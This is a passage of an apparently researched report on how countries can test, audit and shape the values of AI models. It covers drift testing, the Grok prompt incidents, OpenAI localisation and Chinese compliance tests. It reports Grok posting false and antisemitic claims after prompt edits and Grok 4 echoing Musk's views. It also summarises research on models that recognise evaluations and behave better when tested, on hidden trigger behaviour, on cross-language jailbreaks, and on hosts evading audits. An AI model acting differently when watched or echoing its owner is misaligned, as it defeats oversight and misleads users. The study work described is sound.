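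n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old accuracy and p₂ the new one. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in square brackets measure how much the scores vary by chance. With these figures:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

With 100 questions per version, the ministry would detect the fall less than one time in five. To check each of the European Union's 24 official languages separately, it would need more than 16,000 marked answers for each version. Someone who knows both the language and the benefit rules has to write or check the questions, and there may be few such people for Maltese or Irish. Averaging across all languages would take far fewer answers but could hide a serious decline in one of them.

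Changes that affect only rare cases are even easier to miss. Suppose one applicant in 200 has a pension from abroad, and the model's accuracy for this group falls from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy then drops only from 90% to 89.8%. To detect that in a random sample of all cases, the ministry would need about 356,000 questions per version. It would do better to write a few dozen questions about foreign pensions, since a small sample can reveal a 40-point fall. But it can do this only if someone has thought of the group in advance.

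The ministry needs fewer questions if it asks both versions the same ones. If 7% of the answers go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 280 questions are enough to detect the same five-point fall. The ministry has to run the old version before the provider retires it, or have kept that version's answers. A ministry that tests every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changes, so it needs a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm.

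### Checking whether a host serves the model it names

Accuracy tests can miss a change that leaves the score the same. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin examined whether a company that offers an open-weight model is really serving that model. A host might save money by storing the weights with fewer digits, which can alter the model's answers. It might also add a hidden watermark or train the model further.

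Their method compares two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the commercial service and one from the original weights on a trusted machine. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single mismatch means little. The researchers instead measured how similar the texts were within each collection and between the two:

D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

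If both collections come from the same model, D should be close to zero. If D is larger than chance would explain, the service differs from the original. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test typically detected the researchers' deliberate alterations about 77% of the time. They then tested commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's weights.

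The test does not identify the cause of a difference. Hosts may use different software or settings, so a difference does not prove fraud or lower quality. The test also requires the original weights, so customers of a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude cannot use it in this form. They can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, and have to trust that the earlier answers came from the advertised model.

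Later work has made these checks cheaper and found ways around them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Timothée Chauvin and colleagues, uses the probabilities that some services report for each possible next word. It requests a single word at a time and could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many services don't report these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by the same team, uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely. Even a small change to the model can then change which word it returns.

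That method works best when the tester can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October version of its API. Both companies presented these changes as technical updates, but they also take a useful tool away from outside testers.

A host that wants to deceive its customers can make detection much harder. Will Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that tests of text answers need many questions and fail against subtle substitutions, such as sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), designed a test whose questions look like ordinary use, so the host cannot easily recognise them and answer with the genuine model. Cai and colleagues recommend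 secure hardware that can certify which model it is running. The customer would then have to trust the chipmaker, which is also foreign for most countries.

### What testers cannot learn from answers alone

If the ministry's test finds a real drop in accuracy on appeals against benefit decisions, the cause may be new weights, a tighter filter, the cloud host's software or a badly worded document that the ministry's own staff uploaded. The ministry therefore does not know whom to ask to fix it.

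A good test result also cannot rule out a fault that appears only under conditions nobody tested. A model could answer thousands of questions correctly and still behave differently when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Even weights that a country has downloaded can contain such hidden behaviour.

For these reasons, auditors ask for more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access, which lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. Auditors can then search systematically for inputs that cause failures and check whether further training easily brings back a dangerous ability that the provider had suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information,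 such as training data, documentation and the provider's own test results.

Providers have reasons to resist giving auditors their weights and training records. An auditor could leak the weights, and the records may contain trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the provider's premises, or send their tests through a secure connection that never releases the weights. Either arrangement would protect the provider better, but a foreign regulator would need permission from the provider, and perhaps from the provider's home government, to enter the building or open the connection.

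Deeper access is also becoming more useful because models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from 61 sets of tests and real conversations, and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges 0.92. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is. The result may still be valid for the test itself, but it is weaker evidence of how the model treats applicants in ordinary use.

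Someone with access to a model's weights can partly check whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed internal patterns associated with recognizing tests. In some cases the model then behaved worse, which suggests that its good conduct had partly depended on recognizing the tests. An outside tester who sees only the model's answers cannot run this experiment, but can make the questions more realistic, for example by copying the style of real applicants' letters.

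### Joint government tests in ten languages

Small countries can share the work of testing. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led an exercise in which government bodies and their partners from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The languages included English, French, Mandarin, Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts to check how the models handled requests involving privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, and whether users could trick them into ignoring their safeguards.

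*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the report on the exercise, found that the strength of safeguards varied by language and type of harm. A government therefore cannot assume that a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will also refuse it in Kiswahili. Because the models had open weights, every team could test the same version, and another institute can repeat the tests even after the provider retires or replaces it.

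The exercise also tested the common practice of having another AI model mark the answers, which testers use because marking thousands by hand is expensive. The teams had people mark the answers too and found that the AI marker's reliability varied between languages. This is a problem for countries with smaller languages, which have the fewest people qualified to mark answers and may have the most reason to distrust an automated marker.

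## Changes to Grok's political answers and the countries they touched

A ministry can mark a model's answers about disability benefits right or wrong, but it has no answer key for questions about immigration or a head of state, so a model's politics can change without any test score falling. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has produced some of the best-documented changes of this kind, partly because it replies publicly to posts on X, the social network Musk also owns. Users could read the replies Grok gave to others, which they could not have done in a private app, and they noticed within hours when something was wrong.

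### Two ways to change a model's values

Value tuning means shaping what a model says on moral, political and cultural questions, and what it refuses to discuss. A provider can do this through further training. Its staff write example answers or have people score the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This can take days or weeks, and it affects every product that runs on those weights.

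The provider can also edit the system prompt without changing the weights. Every data centre that serves the product can pick up the new text within minutes, so answers may change in Jakarta and Texas at the same time, before anyone has tested the edit.

Prompts are a quick but unreliable way to steer a model. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about what prompts can achieve. Some studies report that a prompt can make a model follow stated values, while others report that models lose track of instructions in long conversations or follow a low-ranking instruction over a high-ranking one.

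Several parties write instructions for the same model. The provider's take priority, followed by those of the company or ministry that builds a service, then the user's. Neumann and colleagues point out that these parties cannot fully see each other's instructions. A ministry may therefore write its prompt without having read the provider's rules that override it.

### "White genocide" in unrelated replies

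At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI explained itself in a statement dated 16 May. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's own rules. Whoever made the change had got around the normal review, and xAI did not say who it was, Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports. The company did not publish the offending instruction either. When users asked Grok, it produced one that told it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". But *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee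 for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a chatbot is a poor witness to its own prompt, because it may invent one.

Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust. xAI did not say whether the same edit was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February, after Grok briefly left out sources critical of Musk.

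xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised a stricter internal review and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. These measures left xAI in charge of checking itself. Outsiders could read the published text, but they had no way to confirm that Grok was running on it.

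South Africans had no part in fixing the problem, although the false claims were about their country. IT-Online, a South African trade publication, carried xAI's statement, but the South African government does not seem to have responded publicly. The replies had stopped within hours, so the government had little left to demand except an explanation of who had caused them and why.

### The July 2025 update and the Turkish courts

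The new safeguards failed in less than two months. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic comments, invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*) and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line on 8 July (Michigan Public, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*).

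xAI later blamed different text. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours until the company disabled the account's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. By removing lines one at a time, xAI found the ones that mattered, and Willison (2025) reproduces them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, so a hateful post was likely to get a hateful reply.

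If that account is right, the prompt xAI had published since May contained only some of the instructions Grok was following. A government official who checked the public file daily would have seen the "politically incorrect" line but apparently not the older instructions.

Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours working on the prompt but could not fix everything because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He expected the next base model to do better. His complaint fits research showing that a few lines in a prompt can quickly set off bad behaviour but may not remove the tendencies that training has left in the model's weights.

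That month, the new Grok 4 also sometimes responded to questions about its opinion by searching for what Musk or xAI had said on the topic and aligning its answer with that. Willison reports that xAI changed the prompt again, adding a line that answers must come from "independent analysis". Before the fix, a voter outside the United States who asked for Grok's opinion of a local dispute could have received an answer based on Musk's views.

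In Turkey, the authorities said that Grok had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. A court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's content on 9 July, according to The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) that the order covered about 50 posts. By xAI's timetable, the company had already ended the faulty update, and with it the replies, at about 1 a.m. that day in Turkey, so the court's order could only hide old posts.

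Two broader Turkish orders had even less effect. Investigators obtained a ban on Grok itself that summer, but nobody enforced it, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. In September another court ordered a block on Grok's X account, citing national security and public order. X had not complied when bianet published *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*. Even if it had, people in Turkey could still have used the Grok chatbot built into X.

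Turkish users might not have gained from stricter enforcement. Turkey routinely blocks news sites and social media. Grok's insults to the president were different from its praise of Hitler, but a court that can remove hate speech from a foreign chatbot can use the same order to remove criticism of the government.

### Image editing and the blocks in Southeast Asia

The next dispute was about images rather than political answers, but it tested national blocks more fully. In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexually explicit images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, making them the first countries to block it, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). The Philippines soon followed. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international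 studies, saw this as the start of a regional pattern in which countries that had been slow to adopt AI rules were now among the first to act.

Malaysia's communications regulator also hired lawyers to begin legal proceedings. It restored access after nearly two weeks, when X had promised "additional preventive and security measures", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February, 22 days after its block began. By then X Corp had committed in writing to stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for handling incidents, MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) reports. The ministry said it would keep checking these measures and might suspend Grok again, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore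 access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

Both governments therefore got promises in exchange for allowing access to Grok. The reported terms do not give officials the right to examine Grok's weights, filters or prompts, so officials would have to check compliance by trying to make forbidden images.

The blocks probably contributed to those promises, but the company also faced other pressure. Governments in Europe and Asia had condemned the images, and the European Union opened an investigation in late January. Grok limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers in response to the criticism. X might have tightened its safeguards even if Indonesia had done nothing, though it would have had less reason to give Indonesia a written commitment.

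### What a country can get by blocking

A government can block a service without the provider's agreement by ordering its own internet companies to cut off access. Turkey's order of September 2025, by contrast, depended on X to withhold the account, and X left it up. A network block also takes users away from the provider. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, so a provider that hopes to sell subscriptions there has a reason to negotiate. A country of two million would have less bargaining power unless its neighbours blocked the service at the same time.

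The images also allowed Indonesia to make a clear demand. Officials could show that Grok had produced them, ask the company to stop, and test Grok again later. South Africa could have made a similar demand in May 2025, because the false claims were easy to recognise, but the company withdrew the instruction before most governments could have responded formally. A slower shift, such as slightly more favourable descriptions of one side in a border dispute, would give officials more time to respond but much less evidence.

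Blocking is also crude. It removes translation help and homework answers along with the fake nudes, while people with a virtual private network, which hides where they are connecting from, may still get through. It does not stop someone abroad from making fake nudes of an Indonesian woman. Blocking also becomes more disruptive as a country relies more on the service. Indonesians who lost Grok in January could use another chatbot the same day, but a school system that had built its lessons around Grok could not switch so easily.

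### Grok in El Salvador's schools

El Salvador had agreed to rely on Grok in its public schools a month before the blocks. On 11 December 2025, five months after Grok praised Hitler, xAI (2025) announced that it would bring Grok to more than 5,000 Salvadoran public schools and over a million pupils within two years. Grok would tutor pupils, following the national curriculum and adjusting to each child's pace. President Nayib Bukele called his country "a testbed for innovation".

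Other governments were making similar deals with American companies. Singer (2026) reports that Microsoft was to supply AI tools and training to more than 200,000 students and teachers in the United Arab Emirates, and that Kazakhstan had arranged ChatGPT Edu for 165,000 educators. The xAI project was larger than either, and most of its users would be children.

The announcement mentioned safety only in general terms. Public accounts of the deal do not specify who writes the tutor's system prompt, whether xAI must warn the ministry before changing it, or who may see pupils' conversations. xAI did say that the project would produce new datasets. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that Jen Kha, a partner at the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in August 2026 that El Salvador had received Grok for its schools for free. If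 so, the government has no payments to withhold if it is unhappy with the service.

The incidents of 2025 might not have affected Salvadoran classrooms. Both faulty prompts were for the account that replies on X, and a school tutor would normally have its own prompt. But Musk traced part of the July problem to the underlying model, and any tutor running on the same weights would have had that part of the problem too. A careful ministry would therefore want to approve prompt changes and test each new model in Spanish before pupils used it.

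By September 2026 the government was reporting good results from a pilot in 171 schools. About seven pupils per school, 1,198 in total, had taken PISA for Schools, an international test of reading, mathematics and science. Bukele said their scores were comparable with the averages for Germany and Sweden. After criticism, he stressed that this was not a national result (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). The pilot schools already had adequate buildings and internet connections, and were willing to take part.

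The scores are even weaker evidence of Grok's effect. Two other companies, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, also supply AI tools to the programme, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026). Published reports do not separate pupils who used Grok from those who used something else. The schools also received teacher training, materials and better connections at the same time, and Bukele said the AI tutors did not deserve all the credit. The wider reform, which the World Bank supports, had begun with ten schools in 2024, before the xAI deal, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026).

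The programme had spread to more than 1,000 schools by September, and Bukele wants it in every public school within 18 months, by March 2028. That is about three months later than xAI originally planned. Having three suppliers gives the ministry some protection, since it could in principle drop Grok and keep the others. How quickly it could do that depends on how many lessons each supplier's tools cover.

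### How much models differ in their politics

The Grok episodes were extreme, but models also differ politically in normal use. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from eight countries. Earlier studies had mostly given models political questionnaires, and the answers often changed with the wording. Buyl and colleagues instead asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, without hinting that they wanted its opinion. They used Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, wherever the model supported the language.

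In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the model that had written it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They then labelled the politicians by the causes they stood for, using 61 labels such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and calculated each model's average rating for each label.

The models' ratings differed most along an axis from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation between them. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively highly. Russian models gave higher ratings to people who favoured Russia or state ownership. The gap widened when models differed in both language and origin. American models in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists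 much more highly than Chinese models in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave better ratings to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive causes, while Grok gave relatively high ratings to people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. A country that switches from one American provider to another may therefore change its chatbot's political slant without intending to.

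The study's list of politicians contained too many Americans and too few Africans. Each model judged its own text, so some of the differences may come from how it judged rather than what it wrote. Buyl and colleagues could not establish why the models differed, since most providers disclose little about training. They also measured tone rather than refusals, which are a separate problem in some Chinese open models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study tested an early Grok from before the incidents of 2025. The comparison also does not show how any provider's model changed between versions.

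All of this evidence is about Grok's answers, not their effect on people's beliefs. Experiments have found that chatbots can shift political opinions, but nobody appears to have measured whether Grok's altered replies did so in South Africa, Turkey or anywhere else.

Buyl and colleagues would rather have providers disclose the choices that shape a model's politics than try to make every model neutral. People disagree about what neutrality is, so a government that enforces it can end up enforcing its own views. They also want buyers to weigh a model's politics alongside price and accuracy, and they want several competing providers so that no single model's slant dominates what people in a country read.

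### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government regulates the neutrality of AI models through its own purchases. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

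Providers may show that they comply by disclosing documents, including the system prompt. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 requires less, mainly standard descriptions of the model and its data, but lets agencies ask for prompts if they need them. Neumann and colleagues criticise the guidance for not requiring anyone to test whether a prompt has the intended effect. They find a related gap in the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI providers, which gives evaluators the system prompt but does not require a new evaluation when the provider edits it. After either disclosure, a provider could make a change like the one in May 2025 without triggering a new check.

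The order covers only what American agencies buy, but it could still affect the answers people abroad receive. A provider might build a separate version for the US government, as Anthropic had for the Pentagon, or it might find it simpler to change the model it sells to everyone. If it changed the model for everyone, a school in Kazakhstan would get one adjusted to an American president's idea of neutrality, even though Kazakhstan's government hadn't asked for any value tuning.

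There seems to be no published evidence that this has happened. To check, researchers would need models' answers to the same political questions from before and after July 2025, collected outside the United States and in several languages. Even a clear shift would be hard to attribute to the order, because providers were also releasing new models and responding to criticism from customers, and they rarely explain why a model's political answers change.

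## Governments and the public as authors of an AI's values

xAI changed Grok's political answers without consulting any of the countries they were about. A government could avoid such surprises by deciding for itself what a chatbot tells its citizens. But this only moves the decision from a foreign company to a ministry, and the people using the chatbot may have no more influence over the ministry. A pupil who dislikes what officials have changed still needs a way to find out about it and to get somebody to reverse it.

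### What OpenAI lets a country change

OpenAI offers governments localised versions of ChatGPT through OpenAI for Countries. CADE's *OpenAI launches OpenAI for Countries to promote democratic AI worldwide* describes the programme as a way to build national AI infrastructure "rooted in democratic values".

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows a local version of ChatGPT to speak with a local accent and follow the national curriculum, but not to alter the substance or balance of the facts. If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI will tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. It also promises to flag added information. For example, if a country banned the publication of opinion polls in the last week of a campaign, a voter who asked ChatGPT for the latest poll would learn that the law had blocked the figures, but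 not what they were.

These promises rest on the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave. A ministry that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model counts as a developer, so its instructions outrank those of the citizen using the chatbot. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them.

Users' protection also depends on which product they have.

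| OpenAI's commitment | ChatGPT sold directly to consumers | Organisations' ChatGPT accounts and services built by developers |
|---|---|---|
| No use for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Applies | Applies |
| Localisation may not override the rule on objectivity | Applies, except where the law requires otherwise | Encouraged |
| Users learn about significant changes to the model's behaviour | Applies | Encouraged |

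The exception for legal compliance is large, because a government that wants ChatGPT to omit something can pass a law, leaving the user with only the notice. OpenAI does not say in its announcement what would happen if the law also banned the notice. The company could still refuse under the commitments that cover every product, but it would decide for itself whether a law amounted to persecution.

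OpenAI's rule "No topic is off limits" is weaker than its name suggests. OpenAI illustrates it with a question about Tiananmen Square, which the model should answer by describing the 1989 massacre. But the rule is only a guideline, and the ban on overriding rules through localisation covers only rules ranked above guidelines. Taken literally, the text would let a local version avoid a sensitive subject even if no law required it to. Another passage describes refusing to discuss controversial topics as a form of steering the user, so a ministry that wanted a subject avoided and OpenAI, if it objected, could each cite the text.

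The rule on objectivity also contains value judgements. The model should present the laws and differing cultural views on whether euthanasia should be legal without taking a side, but it should say plainly that slavery is wrong. How much space it gives each view should depend on how widely the view is accepted and on the evidence for it. The rule does not specify whether this means accepted in Estonia, in the United States or worldwide, and the choice would change the answer to a question such as whether the death penalty is justified.

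OpenAI's staff make these choices. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have written parts of the text, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a group from several departments approves them. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It has revised the Spec twice since October 2025, but its summaries in *Model Release Notes* include no change to the localisation rules.

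OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lets anyone copy and adapt the Model Spec. A government could therefore publish its own version, but it would need OpenAI's cooperation or an open-weight model to put that version into practice.

### The Estonian school pilot

Estonia is OpenAI's first published example of localisation. A public-private foundation called AI Leap provides upper secondary schools with a learning app that runs on ChatGPT Edu. The education ministry and university researchers helped to adapt it, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, and the state pays about half the programme's cost. Schools take part voluntarily. The most visible change is that the app asks pupils questions instead of giving direct answers, a feature described to members of the Irish parliament (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears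 how Estonian schools use AI app*).

Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation, also had politics and culture in mind. "This technology is the face of its makers," he told the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments. The foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to examine the risks, and the work ran from January to June 2026. One of the 12 risks AI Leap lists is "value drift", in which an app controlled by an outside provider conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another is that schools may have too little control over the app to meet their legal duties to pupils. The researchers also warned that a home-grown replacement might be worse and less secure.

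Because ChatGPT Edu is an account for organisations, OpenAI encourages but does not require its administrators to follow the consumer commitments on objectivity and disclosure. An Estonian pupil who suspected that the school app was leaving something out could ask ordinary ChatGPT the same question. Different answers would not prove censorship, because the school app is designed to withhold direct answers.

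Pupils have so far been lukewarm. The app opened to all of them in late January, and by March they had activated 7,700 accounts, with just under half used weekly, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's own report on AI in schools, describes a survey of 182 users. They rated the app 3.07 out of 5, and many more would discourage others from using it than would recommend it. Nobody has yet published results on learning. Estonia is nevertheless extending the programme to more general and vocational schools this school year, according to Eurydice, the EU's education information network.

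OpenAI's report recommends independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto. It also describes rules that Greece adopted in May 2026. These forbid fully automated marking and the profiling of pupils, and require a data-protection assessment before a school introduces AI. Greek officials can enforce such rules on schools without knowing anything about the model's weights.

### A version for the Emirati government

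On the day OpenAI published its approach to localisation, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, on a version for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

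OpenAI would train its existing model further, because training a new one would cost too much. People in the UAE would still have the global version of ChatGPT, which would show a notice when Emirati law restricted an answer.

The details of the plan Albergotti reported were unsettled, and the claim about the monarchy's line comes from a single unnamed source. But OpenAI's Model Spec would allow such a version. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and the model does so without revealing the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A government that commissioned a chatbot for its civil servants could give it a political slant in the same way.

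OpenAI would have more reason to object if the government used this version to answer the public, because the company's ban on manipulation and on eroding participation in civic life applies to every customer. However, Emirati users have no formal way to make OpenAI enforce that ban.

### Official values and compulsory tests in China

China's government sets values for AI by law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require chatbots offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, along with discrimination and other harms. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

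A technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains how to test for this. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without the 5% limit, a provider could pass by making its model refuse anything political. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

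Chinese officials also test AI models. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that the country's internet regulator was putting batches of questions to companies' models, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

On paper, the Chinese tests are more systematic than anything a localised ChatGPT has to pass. OpenAI has published a set of tests for the Model Spec, but no government requires a local version to pass them before it reaches schools. But the Chinese tests measure whether a model conforms to official values, and the public does not see the questions or the scores.

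Chinese users can report a service that breaks the rules, and providers must handle complaints. Neither procedure helps someone who thinks the rules are wrong, or who wants an honest answer about 1989. The measures do not require a notice like OpenAI's, so a user may not learn that anything is missing. The regulator did invite public comments on a draft in 2023 and then softened it. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The change mainly helped companies, and the requirement to uphold official values stayed.

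### Asking people directly

AI companies have experimented with asking the public what values a model should have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people can submit statements and vote on one another's.

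The researchers kept statements that had broad support across the opinion groups found in the voting. They merged similar statements and turned the result into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that this public constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

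Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test of stereotypes about nine social characteristics, including age and disability. Anthropic did not make that model the standard Claude, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3.

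Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the constitution included neither position. This method finds rules that most people accept, but the model will still get questions that people disagree about, and Anthropic decided how to train it to handle those.

OpenAI began with pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules, according to *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior*. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the participants were not representative, but that their views led to some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort in which more than 1,000 people around the world compared possible answers to questions about values and explained their preferences. OpenAI looked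 for places where their preferences conflicted with the Model Spec and drew up possible changes. OpenAI says it adopted some of these in September 2025 and rejected others, including one that would have allowed more politically tailored content.

A sample of 1,000 people is too small to represent most countries. If researchers drew it in proportion to the world's population, it would probably include no Estonians.

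For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate the answers. Different groups raised different subjects and preferred different models, so a different mix of participants could have changed how the models ranked. Nearly all the conversations were in English, which excluded many of the people localisation is meant to serve. The researchers published the data for others to use but did not change a commercial model themselves.

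The developers of Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, wrote a charter based on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and used it to train the model's answers to controversial questions. They also surveyed about 160 Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly agreed with the charter's principles. But the residents were endorsing a text that experts had drafted, and general principles are easier to agree with than particular answers.

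### Does the state speak for its people?

Supporters of government control can argue that people should have a say in the systems that affect them, and that the state speaks for the people on its territory, so the state should set the values of the AI they use.

The claim that affected people deserve a say is attractive but hard to limit. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that, taken seriously, it would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. For example, what Grok told Americans about South Africa affected South Africans. One reply is that people's influence should depend on how much is at stake for them. A disabled claimant whose income depends on a chatbot's advice would then deserve more say than a foreigner whom it describes unfairly, though the foreigner would still deserve some.

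How well a state speaks for its people varies by state and by group. Estonia is a favourable case, because voters can replace a government that misuses the school app. Yet taxes and defence influence elections far more than chatbots do, and many of the app's users are under 18 and cannot vote for parliament. The governing party could also define neutrality to suit itself, as critics of the American order on "woke AI" fear. A defender of state control can reply that every democracy already decides what its schools teach, usually through expert bodies, and that OpenAI has no mandate from Estonian voters. This is a good argument for letting Estonia shape a school app, but a weaker one for letting it shape the chatbot that adults use at home, because democracies generally do not let ministers edit what adults read.

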